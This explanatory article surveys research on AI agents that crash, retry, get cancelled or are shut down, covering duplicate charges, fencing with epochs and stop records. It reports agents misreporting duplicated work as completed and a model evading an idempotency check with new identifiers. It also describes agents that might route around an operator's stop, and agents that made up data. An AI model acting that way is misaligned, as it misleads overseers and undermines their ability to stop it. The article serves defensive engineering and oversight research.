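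The study found 122 fixes by developers for failures of this kind, and about a third solved only part of the problem. Thirteen of the fixes were meant to let an agent finish its work before shutdown, but only two gave it enough time.

### What has changed since

By version 1.2.9, LangChain had fixed two bugs that made LangGraph repeat finished work after a pause. LangGraph 1.2 also added a way to stop a run after its current super-step and save a checkpoint, and LangChain's *Agent Server changelog* lists a newer option to resume runs stopped this way. Both features help with a graceful shutdown, but a hard kill leaves no time to use them. Even a graceful stop has to wait for the current node to finish, including any retries.

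Khan's results may not all apply to the current LangGraph, which had reached version 1.2.24 by November 20, 2026, according to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes*. Concurrent access was still a concern in September, when a user on LangChain's forum asked LangChain to test whether a store rejects writes from a process that another has replaced (*A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*). The developers of pydantic-graph removed its saving and resuming features in version 2.

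Other companies are adding durable execution to existing agents. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* lets developers run each LangGraph node either as a recorded step or as deterministic code that Temporal can replay. Vercel's *Making every harness durable* introduces a library that lets sessions of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex survive crashes.

In October 2026, Schneider announced a similar addition to goose, an open-source agent, in *Introducing Dapr Durable Execution for goose*. The addition records each finished turn of the conversation so that goose doesn't repeat it after a crash. But one turn can include many actions, and Schneider, whose company Diagrid helps develop the software, says that actions in an interrupted turn still need protection against repeats.

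## Do AI agents repeat or damage things when they recover?

A journal or checkpoint shows a restarted agent which steps finished, but not whether an interrupted action took effect. In many agents, the language model then decides what to do. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes three possible mistakes. If the billing agent's request to charge customer B got no reply, the agent may repeat the request and charge B twice, assume it worked and never charge B, or refund a payment that B never made.

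### A test with a hidden ledger

Li built LIMBO to measure how agents handle such cases. It simulates a company with six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents get ordinary jobs, such as announcing a software release on two platforms and emailing the team, and are told to do everything exactly once. LIMBO makes one of the agent's requests go wrong and keeps a hidden ledger of what actually happened. A program then compares the ledger with the task, so no person or model has to judge the result.

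LIMBO has twelve kinds of fault. Four look like a timeout to the agent: the request never ran, it ran but the reply was lost, or it took effect late, either 90 seconds after the agent sent it or after a random delay of 40 seconds to two hours. Two produce a general server error (code 500), and the request may have either failed or succeeded. In another, a batch of database entries stops halfway. In another, the network delivers a request twice, but the agent sees an ordinary success. The remaining four are clear refusals, for reasons such as an outage or a rate limit.

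Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models from five companies. Most episodes used a minimal harness, and the rest used GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or Codex CLI, which people use for real work. The table shows how often agents in the minimal harness duplicated an action. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only 87% of its planned episodes.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
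|---|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the service reported an error | Error 500 | 8% | 47% |
| It took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

After a timeout, the frontier models usually checked whether the action had happened before trying again, but this check can't find a request that is still on its way.

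Models differed most on late requests. GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 68% and Grok 4.7 72%. In one run, GPT-6 Astra looked for its missing post, didn't find it, and asked the on-call operator for help instead of posting again. The models had nearly identical results on requests delivered twice, because the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong. The 74% therefore mostly reflects how many of Li's simulated services lack protection against repeats.

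All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a late request still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose listings lag by two or three minutes. They waited that long from the timeout, but the request had taken effect after the timeout, so it wasn't in the listing yet.

Agents duplicated only 13% of actions on services with no listing to check, compared with 28% to 31% on services that had one. Without a listing, they usually asked the operator. The simulated operator always knows the truth, but a real one may not.

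LIMBO shows how agents behave after a fault, not how often such faults occur in real services. The instruction to act exactly once also improved the results. When Li removed it for six models, duplicates of late requests rose from 58% to 71%. Duplicates after faults that a check could resolve rose from 12% to 22%, mostly in the weaker models.

### Why checking cannot guarantee a single effect

Li proves that better checking can't solve the problem of late requests. Suppose an agent sends a charge without an idempotency key and gets no reply:

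1. The request may be lost for good. To finish the task in that case, the agent has to send the charge again at some point, say within ten minutes.
2. The request may instead be delayed and take effect after 20 minutes.
3. For the first ten minutes, the agent sees the same thing in both cases, a timeout and a list of charges without the new one.
4. An agent that acts only on what it sees therefore behaves the same way in both cases and sends the charge again.
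5. If the first request was only delayed, it then takes effect too, and the customer pays twice.

However long an agent waits, a delayed request may still take effect afterward, unless the service guarantees that requests take effect within a known time or not at all. With that guarantee, the agent can wait that long, allow for any lag in the listing, and check. Few services publish such a limit. Without one, an agent can avoid the risk only by leaving the task unfinished or asking someone who can find out what happened.

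A second proof shows that one idempotency key is enough:

1. The agent attaches the same key to every copy of the request.
2. The service carries out each key at most once. The delayed original, the retry and any copy made by the network therefore have at most one effect between them.
3. The agent repeats the request until it gets an acknowledgment, so the request has at least one effect.

Together, these ensure that the operation takes effect exactly once, as long as the agent reuses the key from its first attempt and the service still has that key stored. LIMBO's agents kept running after each fault, so the key was still in their history, but an agent restarted after a hard kill would need a saved copy of it.

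*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) grades agents by the same reasoning. A retry is justified only if a valid key protects it or reliable evidence shows that the first attempt has ended without any effect. Any other retry is unjustified even if it happens to work, because the agent couldn't tell its situation from one in which retrying would have caused a duplicate.

### Offering keys on every write

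In LIMBO's standard setup, only two of the eleven kinds of request that need an idempotency key accept one. Li then let all eleven accept a key, described the option to the agents, and changed nothing else. Across four models, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% overall, from 61% to 9% for late requests, and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice.

Agents attached idempotency keys in 98% of episodes with a fault. They retried late requests with the original key 432 times and caused no duplicates. The duplicates that did occur came from 56 retries where the first attempt had no key and two where the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end.

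Li also tested harnesses that assume a limit on delays and wait that long before checking:

| Method | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Exactly-once success, delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average simulated time per episode, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Harness waits 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Harness waits 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
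| Harness waits 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Harness attaches keys to every request | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting works very well if delays are short and predictable. If they vary widely, keys are faster and more reliable. The exact figures for varying delays depend on the range Li chose.

The choice of harness made little difference. Across the four harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol caused duplicates in 35% to 37% of episodes under the standard setup and in none when every service accepted idempotency keys. But automatic retries, which many client libraries perform, reduced exactly-once success from 72% to 50% because they repeated requests before the model could check anything.

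A safety layer that checks before retrying didn't help much either. Li copied the method from *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, and exactly-once success changed by at most three percentage points for any of four models. In another version, Li told the model that the harness would check before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol's requests for operator help then fell from 12% to 3% of late-request episodes, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

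Users would rarely find out about duplicates from the agents' reports. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes with at least one duplicate, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. An operator who has to clean up after an agent therefore needs records from the services it used.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, also found that idempotency keys work only if the service recognizes them. They ran each of 12 workflows once normally and once with a lost reply, and counted how often the agent recovered in cases it could normally complete. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, the recovery rate was 33% when every change had a key, because only three of the 12 workflows used services that recognized keys. When the researchers made all the services recognize them, the rate was 97%, with no duplicates.

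In four workflows where one call made several changes and failed partway, repeating the call never led to a full recovery, with or without an idempotency key. Checking what had already been done worked in one workflow, where the agent could see that a new cloud service existed and go on to direct traffic to it. In a workflow using Git, a lock file left by the interrupted step blocked the retry.

### When the agent's own code fails partway

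Some agents write short programs instead of making one tool call at a time. A program may add an item to a shopping cart, save an address and then fail while placing the order. The first two changes have already happened. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) looked for such failures, none of them deliberately caused, in 13,988 recorded runs of AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. It found 1,897 programs that had failed after at least one call meant to change something. In 71% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and made the same calls again.

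They then examined a random sample of 200 failures, half from models released before 2025 and half from newer ones. They replayed each run and compared the database before the failed program, just after it, and at the end. In 145 cases the program had demonstrably changed something, and in 143 of those they could determine whether the agent's next actions did harm. The actions did harm in 30 of the 143. After weighting for the mix of older and newer models, the estimated rate of harm is 24.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.6% to 34.4%.

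| Kind of harm | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an effect | 20 | Saving several copies of an address under new names |
| Destroying existing data | 4 | Emptying a cart that already had items in it before the run |
| Making a wrong new change | 6 | Saving the text of a message as a street address |

All 30 violations remained at the end of the run. The researchers also tested a monitor that looks for repeated calls. It caught 75% of duplicates but only 41% of all harm across the whole sample, which includes cases where they couldn't confirm a partial change.

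The kind of harm varied by model. For GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, 15 of 17 harmful recoveries were duplicates, compared with four of 11 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Because gpt-oss-20b ran in only one setup, the setup rather than the model may have caused the difference.

The sample is weak evidence about current frontier models. Only nine of the 200 cases used models from 2026, and gpt-oss-20b accounted for 77 of the 143. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved the shopping app. The researchers don't claim that the partial failures caused all the harm, since an agent can order the wrong product without any failure. Two AI annotators labeled the cases, and one of the researchers reviewed every case labeled harmful.

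### Why the results on keys differ

Trofimov and Novikov also tested whether keys would help these agents. They replayed 17 of the runs up to the failure and let gpt-oss-20b continue. A wrapper around the apps prompted the model to give each operation an identifier and returned the saved result if the model reused an identifier.

The wrapper made no detectable difference: six runs had a harmful recovery without it and five with it. Seven runs had one when the researchers also blocked any change that bypassed the wrapper. When the model wrote new code, it usually gave the same operation a new identifier. In a related test, the wrapper reported a conflict on three attempts to repeat finished work, and each time the model got around it by choosing a new identifier.

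To repeat a call, LIMBO's agents only had to copy the original request, including its key, from the conversation. The AppWorld agent wrote a new program, perhaps with the steps in a different order or with different details. It had to recognize when a line in the new program did the same job as one in the old program, and then reuse the old line's identifier. The state of the apps could also have changed by then, making some repeated calls correct.

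The two tests also used different models. LIMBO tested keys with four frontier models and one weaker one, while the AppWorld pilot used only a 20-billion-parameter model with one prompt. Neither study tested frontier models on rewritten programs with keys, so the effect of rewriting is hard to separate from that of using a weaker model. Trofimov and Novikov cite *When to Cross the Rubicon*, a study of simulated crashes in which agents made new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. That suggests the problem isn't confined to small models.

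### Who should assign an operation's identity?

The simplest option is to let the model choose the key, as in LIMBO. This often works, but small changes in wording can make it fail. Liu and colleagues told three models that a request had timed out, gave them its original key, and explained that only this key would prevent a duplicate. They sometimes added a line containing an unrelated key. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always retried with the right key. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 cases when the unrelated key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only ten of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30 cases, Luna used the wrong key 11 times and left the task unresolved 19 times. The test covered only four tasks, with one decision in each.

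The harness could instead compute the key from the content of the request. Trofimov and Novikov checked how this would have worked in their 30 harmful recoveries. Depending on how closely the details had to match, the harness would have recognized 100 to 118 of the 132 harmful changes as repeats of earlier calls. It would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries, but in none of the six where the agent made a wrong new change.

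Content-based keys would also have blocked correct actions. In 30 of the confirmed cases, 23 of them harmless, the keys would have matched a total of about 250 changes that the task required. For example, an agent may add a product to the cart, clear the cart after the store rejects the order, and then need to add the same product again. UndoBench computes its keys from content and assumes that identical calls within one task are repeats.

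The third option is for the program that runs the agent to assign each operation an identifier and save it. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this with a service that recognizes the identifiers. It caused no repeated effects in 200 crashes and replays, while three simpler designs caused 117 each. To recover, the system also had to ask the service what had happened. When Xu turned off that step, the system still caused no duplicates, but in 100 crashes that came after an effect, it could never tell whether the action had succeeded.

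Xu recorded the models' requests in advance and replayed them unchanged, so the runtime never had to determine whether a rewritten request was the same operation. This is easy to determine if a developer has defined the steps, such as one charge for invoice 1042. If the agent invents its own steps as it goes, even a runtime that saves every identifier may not be able to match a rewritten request to the right one. For actions like payments, an identifier based on the business record, such as the invoice, is therefore safer than one based on code the model writes.

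No idempotency key prevents an agent from emptying the wrong cart. Trofimov and Novikov recommend limiting what an agent may change during recovery and checking the final state against the task.

### How the error reaches the model

The model's next action also depends on how the harness reports a failure. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models on errors that required different responses: retrying the call, correcting it, or stopping and telling the user. The study varied where the error appeared in the conversation, whether it came with a sentence of advice, and whether the failed call stayed in the history.

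In the first study, five of six models retried a call at most 37% of the time after a temporary error in the tool's reply, where errors usually appear. When the researchers removed the failed call and described the error in a note with the user's request, those five almost always retried. But removing the call made Llama models much worse at stopping after permanent errors. Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped 95% of the time in the original format but only 2% of the time with the call removed. It stopped every time when the researchers kept the call and put the same note in a new user message. For most other models, this format worked about as well as removing the call.

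Woo and colleagues built this format into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with broken tools, it raised the success rate after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet. In a small test, a coding agent that was denied access to data reported the problem in all 12 runs with the format. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 50% to 67% of runs, depending on the model, and sometimes made up the data.

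The history can also mislead an agent if it doesn't match the state of the outside system. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped AppWorld agents just after they had changed a database. They set the recorded reply to say that the change had succeeded or failed, and separately kept or removed the change itself. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the tasks, with these average success rates:

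| Recorded reply | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| "Failed" | 45% | 38% |
| "Succeeded" | 28% | 49% |

A harness that records an action as done before it happens could therefore make recovery harder if the process is killed in between. In a separate experiment on another benchmark, an agent had saved a wrong value. The next model got 66% of the remaining items right when a note pointed out the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative. Rewriting the history as though the agent had saved the right value lowered the share to 44%, from 50% with the history unchanged, because the wrong value was still there. The two edits also differed in other ways, such as where the correction appeared, which may explain some of the difference between their effects.

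A clearer error message can also make a duplicate more likely. For temporary errors, Woo and colleagues told the model that retrying the same call "is expected to succeed". Their controlled tests used tools that only read data, so a retry could do no harm. They warn against giving this advice for payments and other actions with outside effects unless the service can detect a repeat or someone has checked what happened to the first attempt.

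## Does killing an agent stop its effects?

If an operator kills the billing agent because its prices are wrong, the agent's process ends, but charges it has already started can still go through. Operators can also cancel a run by asking the agent's framework to end the task while the process stays alive, but this often stops even less.

### How an effect can land late

Several kinds of work can outlast a stop:

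- **A tool on another thread.** A thread is one of several lines of execution inside a process. If the framework runs a tool on its own thread, cancelling the run may not end that thread.
- **A request already sent.** The payment company may charge customer B after the agent is gone.
- **A queued message.** If the agent has put "charge C" in a queue, another program will pick it up and make the charge.
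- **A delegated subtask.** The agent may have asked a second agent, on another company's machine, to bill C.
- **A credential that still works elsewhere.** The agent may have given another program a token that lets it make charges. The token works until it expires or someone revokes it.

A hard kill ends every thread in the process, so it stops the tool running on another thread, unless that tool has already sent its request. It does nothing about the other four.

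Commands that run as separate processes are less predictable. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports tests of Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi built. In the mode that runs a single job without a window, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. The harness immediately returned "aborted before completion", but the command still finished and took effect in all three trials. Another command, which had a three-second timeout, also finished its work even though the harness reported that it had timed out.

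When the harness itself crashed, the command stopped too in all three trials, so crashing the harness was more effective here than ordering the command to stop. In other harnesses, though, Joshi saw commands survive a crash. One remedy is for the harness to kill the command's whole process group, which includes the other processes the command started. The false report is a separate problem, because a model that reads "aborted before completion" may well run the command again.

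### Cancelling a run in six frameworks

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested cancellation and timeouts in six agent frameworks in July 2026. The tests used no language model, because whether a framework stops a tool doesn't depend on which model called it. Each test ran a very small workflow of ordinary functions, in which the tool added one entry to a log when a real tool would send an email or take a payment. Khan decided in advance that a framework failed if the entry appeared after the program that started the run was notified that the run had stopped. Each result was the same in at least three separate environments.

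An async tool gives up control whenever it waits for something, such as a server's reply, while a blocking tool keeps its thread until it finishes.

| Framework | Cancelled during a blocking tool on another thread | Cancelled during an async tool | Deadline passed during a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Late effect | No late effect | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect | No result | No late effect |
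| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Late effect | No late effect | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Late effect | No late effect | No late effect with async tools; refuses to put a timeout on a blocking tool |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Late effect | No result | The tool finishes and takes effect before the timeout is reported |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Does not apply | Late effect | Late effect |

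In all five Python frameworks, a blocking tool could still take effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. Python can interrupt an async tool at a point where it is waiting, but has no ordinary way to stop a thread from outside. Whether a cancelled payment goes through can therefore depend on how a programmer wrote the payment function, which an operator pressing "cancel" can't see.

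Whether cancelling an operation stops it also depends on the programming language. JavaScript can't interrupt an async operation that has started, so LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, acknowledged the cancellation while the operation kept running. The same logic stopped cleanly in Python.

The timeout results are harder to compare. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline outside the framework. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and still let the effect happen. The OpenAI framework's refusal is the most cautious response, since it doesn't offer a timeout it can't enforce.

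Pausing a run for approval can fail in a similar way. Five of the frameworks can ask a person for approval before an action (CrewAI asks only after a tool has run). In all five, if the agent started another action in the same step as the request for approval, that action took effect during the pause, so a rejection came too late to stop it. Khan ran four live models on LangGraph with three tasks chosen because they tend to produce this pattern, and it happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark by other researchers, models mostly made their changes one at a time, so the problem may be much rarer in ordinary use.

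The workflows show that late effects can happen, but not how often. Khan also found two public user reports of failed cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph agent didn't stop when its run was cancelled. In the other, a LlamaIndex workflow kept running until it finished, despite a cancellation or timeout.

### Durable execution does not solve this

Khan repeated the tests on Temporal, the durable-execution system, which handled resuming well. Khan shut down the program running a workflow after one of its steps had taken effect, then had a new program replay the whole history. Temporal returned the step's recorded result, and the effect happened only once.

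Cancellation worked only if the step checked for it and stopped. A long step in Temporal can send heartbeats, regular signals that it is still working, and Temporal's replies tell it about a cancellation. A blocking step that sent no heartbeats took effect after the caller had seen the run cancelled, but the same step with heartbeats received the cancellation and did nothing. A step that ran past its deadline also took effect after the caller had seen a timeout. Temporal's documentation describes this behavior, so these are design limits, not bugs. An agent on Temporal can therefore be safe to resume and still charge a customer after someone cancels it.

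### What MCP and A2A promise

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside software. Under the MCP specification, a server that receives a cancellation for an ordinary request should stop work and send no response, but it may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished or the request can't be cancelled. The client should ignore any response that arrives after it sends the cancellation. If a charge went through just before the cancellation arrived, the client may therefore discard the only message confirming the charge.

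The effect of a hard kill depends on the type of connection. Over the web, a server must treat a lost connection as a cancellation, so killing the agent cancels its open requests. With a local server that communicates through standard input and output, the client has to send a cancellation message, which a killed client can't do.

For longer jobs, a server can return a task ID, and the client checks back later. The task is meant to outlast the client, so killing the agent doesn't cancel it. Someone has to send a cancel request. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge that request, but not to stop the work, so the task may continue to show as "working" and end as "completed". The client may delete its records of the task as soon as it asks for cancellation, so an operator who wants to know what happened should keep the task ID.

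Tool developers also have to support cancellation. The Model Context Protocol's Ruby library doesn't forcibly end a tool's code, so a long-running tool has to check for cancellation itself, much like a step in Temporal.

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that lets one agent hand a task to another. According to Google Cloud's reference page for its cancel method, clients should expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation. The task could still have effects after the updates stop. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe A2A's cancellation as an attempt that doesn't guarantee all the underlying work has stopped. They consider this reasonable, because no protocol can recall work that has passed the point of no return.

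### Refusing late requests where they arrive

Since the sender can't always be stopped, the receiving system needs a fence, which is a check that rejects requests from a run that someone has stopped or replaced. One way to build a fence is with an epoch, a number that goes up at each stop. Every request carries the epoch of the run that sent it, and the receiver stores the lowest epoch it will accept.

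Suppose the company sends all its charges through its own payment gateway, which forwards them to the payment company. The billing agent is running in epoch 7:

1. The agent sends a request to charge B, labeled 7, and the network delays it.
2. The operator kills the agent and raises the current epoch to 8. From now on, nobody can get new permissions under epoch 7.
3. The gateway saves 8 as its minimum, in durable state.
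4. The delayed request arrives. The gateway compares 7 with 8 and refuses it, so B doesn't pay.

If the request arrives between steps 2 and 3, the gateway still accepts it. A stop doesn't reach several systems at the same instant, so the gateway has to record what it accepted before it installed the fence. It also has to accept or reject each request and install the fence in one definite order, or a request could pass the check under the old minimum and go out after the new one was in place. The epoch has to be part of a credential that the agent can't alter, because a runaway agent could otherwise change its epoch to 8.

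The fence blocks any late sender, including an agent that froze, lost its lease and then resumed as if it still held the lock. It also blocks a resumed agent that presents the old epoch, so an authorized restart needs new permissions under the new epoch.

Zhu and Wang tested which part of this procedure determines the outcome. In their simulation, a separate worker process had already scheduled an effect when the order to cancel arrived. The worker acknowledged the cancellation but then tried to carry out the effect.

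| What the controller had done | What happened to the late effect |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the work | Accepted in 2 of 2 cases |
| Cancelled it and raised the epoch, with no fence at the receiver | Accepted in 1 of 1 |
| Cancelled it, raised the epoch and installed the fence | Refused in 2 of 2 |

The fence also worked in one case after a restart and in another where a process was using information it had read before the stop. These tests demonstrate a mechanism, with only one or two cases each. They simulated effects as records in a local file and used no outside service.

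Khan built SoundGate, a fence that runs outside the agent framework and cancels runs by name, without using epochs. Each tool must get its permission immediately before acting, and once an operator cancels a run, SoundGate refuses everything that run submits. A leftover thread can keep computing, but SoundGate blocks its charge. In tests on all six frameworks, SoundGate refused the requests that tools made after a cancellation. By default, it keeps its list of cancelled runs in memory. It can also save each cancellation to disk before confirming it, and with that option on, the fence survived a hard kill of SoundGate. A tool that can't reach SoundGate must refuse to act. In a small test, SoundGate allowed all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each.

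A fence covers only the requests that pass through it. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to SoundGate, that tool's effects go out unchecked. Khan's answer is to have the operating system block every network connection except the one to SoundGate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error. SoundGate also can't recall a charge it has already allowed. It detects repeated actions only within one run, so a new run that takes over the job could charge B again unless the payment company recognizes the idempotency key.

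### Why three signs of a stop are not proof

To confirm that an agent has stopped, an operator might check that its process has exited, the cancellation was acknowledged and its access token no longer works. Zhu and Wang give an example in which all three are true and the agent's earlier actions still have a new effect. Before the stop, the agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the process exit. A worker on another machine still picks up the queued message and turns the reservation into a purchase.

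An agent's effects can continue after it appears to have been stopped. Its process may exit but leave work running elsewhere. A server that acknowledges a stop order has received it but may not have carried it out. Revoking the agent's token blocks new requests that use it, but a system may already have accepted a job under that token, cached an earlier check of it, or issued a second token based on it.

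Checking every system for remaining work can also miss a message in transit. One system may report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and another may report an empty inbox just before that message arrives. Both reports are correct, but neither includes the message. Distributed checkpoints have the same problem, which Zhu and Wang solve by matching each sent message with a record of what happened to it.

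Zhu and Wang's standard of proof requires a complete list of the systems through which the run could act. Every system that can carry out an effect must have a fence and a record of what it accepted before the fence went up, and every message must be accounted for. A worker that also serves another job can continue only after switching explicitly to that job's permissions. Zhu and Wang prove that when all these conditions hold, no listed system can accept another effect under the old epoch. The proof depends on the list being complete and the systems' records being accurate. The fences don't undo anything that happened before they went up.

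Few outside services offer all of this, so a program that checks for a complete stop needs three possible results: stopped, not stopped and unknown. If the payment company has no fence and no way to look up pending requests, a yes-or-no answer about B's charge would be a guess. Zhu and Wang don't let a timeout turn "unknown" into "stopped", since a delayed charge may still go through. If the program finds any work still active, it returns "not stopped", even if other systems fail to reply. An operator who gets "unknown" for the payment company knows where to keep looking and shouldn't tell B yet that the charges are over.

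## How can a system that restarts itself be made to stay off?

Even after an operator has accounted for every pending charge, the billing agent may start again. Crash recovery treats a dead process as an accident to repair, but an operator who orders a shutdown wants the process to stay dead. The supervisor may receive the same report, that SIGKILL ended the process, whether Linux killed the agent because the machine ran out of memory or an operator killed it because it was charging ten times too much.

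### How supervisors decide what to restart

In Erlang, a developer chooses a restart type for each process. The supervisor always restarts a permanent process, restarts a transient one only if it ended abnormally, and never restarts a temporary one. A hard kill counts as abnormal, so permanent and transient processes both restart. By default, if processes fail more than once in five seconds, the supervisor shuts down everything it supervises and then itself, leaving the supervisor above it to handle the failure.

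An operator can instead tell the Erlang supervisor to end a process, and the supervisor leaves it down. But the supervisor keeps that order only in memory. If the supervisor crashes, its replacement starts every process on the original list, including the one the operator stopped.

On most Linux machines, a program called systemd starts and supervises services. If a service's Restart= setting is "on-failure", systemd restarts it when it exits with an error or dies from SIGKILL. If the setting is "always", systemd also restarts it after a normal exit. With either setting, the service stays off if an administrator stops it with the command "systemctl stop". If an operator instead sends SIGKILL directly to the process, systemd restarts the service, by default after a tenth of a second.

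The exception also covers only automatic restarts. A service that normally starts with the machine will start again at the next reboot, and a timer or another service may start it sooner. To prevent this, the administrator needs a separate command, "systemctl mask", which makes every attempt to start the service fail until someone reverses it. Similarly, under Docker's "always" policy, a container that a user has stopped starts again when Docker itself restarts, while under "unless-stopped" it stays down.

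Kubernetes works from a declared state. If an operator declares that three copies of a program should run, Kubernetes starts or stops copies until there are three. When someone deletes a copy, Kubernetes replaces it, whatever the reason for the deletion. To stop the program, the operator has to change the declared number to zero. Even that change may not last, because many companies keep their declarations in a file and run another tool that reverses any change not made in the file.

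Restart limits don't solve this problem. By default, systemd stops restarting a service after five starts in ten seconds, while Kubernetes keeps restarting it at intervals that grow to five minutes. The overcharging agent runs without crashing until the operator kills it, then restarts successfully on the first attempt, so neither mechanism stops it.

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that runs agents for homes, laboratories and factories, such as one that turns on a lamp when a camera detects a person. A language model writes the agents' code. If an agent keeps crashing, the delay before each restart grows to minutes and then to as much as an hour, but Wactorz keeps restarting it. Kasnesis and colleagues reason that when something an agent depends on breaks down, it usually recovers, and that an agent that was no longer restarted would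 stay down until someone noticed. The exception is an agent whose code fails to compile, which Wactorz reports to the user without restarting it. Wactorz also saves its list of agents, so rebooting the machine brings them all back.

Wactorz can ask a language model to rewrite an agent that keeps failing. In a demonstration, the user requested a counter that would divide by zero on reaching ten. It failed three times in four seconds, the model removed the division, and the counter went on to 11 and 12. Kasnesis and colleagues write, "A repair restores liveness, not intent." If a developer made an agent raise an error whenever someone ordered it to stop, the model might treat that error as a bug and remove it. Recovery software therefore needs a way to distinguish an order to stop from a failure.

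### Recording the stop before the kill

A stop record is a durable note that someone ordered a system to stop, and every program able to start the system has to check for it. A crash leaves no such note, so a supervisor that checks can tell an ordered stop from an accident. For the billing agent, a stop could work like this:

1. The operator orders the stop through a tool that verifies the operator's identity and authority.
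2. The tool saves a stop record with the job it covers, the operator's name, the time and the reason, and waits until the record is on disk.
3. The tool raises the epoch at the payment gateway, so that the fence there refuses late charges.
4. The tool kills the agent's processes.
5. The supervisor detects the death, finds the stop record and leaves the agent down.

As with a write-ahead log, the order matters: the tool has to save the record before it kills the agent. Otherwise, the supervisor could start a new agent before the record existed. If the tool crashes between the two steps, the agent keeps running for the moment, but the operator can safely repeat the whole procedure.

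The supervisor may still check for a stop record just before the tool saves one, and then start the agent just after the kill. To prevent this, each new process can add itself to a list of running processes in the same database transaction that checks for a stop record. If this transaction comes before the stop record, the tool finds the new process on the list and kills it. If it comes afterward, the transaction fails and the process exits. This works only if the tool reads the list after saving the record and the database puts the two transactions in a definite order.

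A supervisor is only one of the programs that may start the agent:

| Program | Why it would start the agent after a kill | What it should do when there is a stop record |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The process died | Leave it down |
| Scheduler | The next billing run is due | Skip the run and alert someone |
| Message queue | No worker acknowledged "charge C" | Hold the message |
| Durable-execution system | The journal contains an unfinished run | Keep the journal without replaying it |
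| Parent agent | The subtask it delegated returned no result | Report that an operator stopped the work |

The parent agent is the hardest to control because it may look for another way to finish the job. If its harness returns only a general error, the parent may launch an agent with a different name or charge C itself. The stop record therefore has to identify the work, not just a process or an agent, and the harness has to check that record without relying on the model.

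This design also assumes that one organization controls all these programs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organization governs every agent from shared environments in which no member can control the whole. In a shared environment, a company can make its own programs check the stop record, but it needs an agreement with the other companies to have their programs check it too.

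### What can defeat a stop record

The designers may have missed something that starts the system. For example, a forgotten job on an old server might launch the billing agent every night without checking for a stop record. To limit the damage, the service that issues the agent's payment credentials can also check for a stop and withhold them during one. The job can then still launch the agent, but the agent can't charge anyone. It may still run up a bill for model calls if those use a different credential.

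A network failure may cut a supervisor off from the stop record. If the supervisor restarts an agent anyway, it may override a stop. If it waits, every crashed agent stays down until the connection returns, even if nobody meant to stop it. Waiting is usually better for an agent that moves money, but perhaps not for one that detects smoke. A local copy of the record helps during brief outages, but it won't include stops issued since it was last updated.

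Neither choice stops an agent that is already running on the other side of the break, because the operator's kill command can't reach it. Wactorz, for example, can move agents to small computers that supervise them locally. Such an agent could keep running and restarting while its machine is out of contact.

Restoring a backup can erase a stop. Suppose an operator stops the agent on Friday, the database fails on Saturday, and an administrator restores Thursday's copy. That copy has no stop record, so the next scheduled run starts as usual. To avoid this, the company can keep stop records in a separate store that nobody rolls back with the business data. It can also treat any restored system as stopped until a person confirms otherwise. The fence also helps if the gateway has kept its own minimum epoch of 8, because the gateway will refuse requests from a restored system that still uses epoch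 7.

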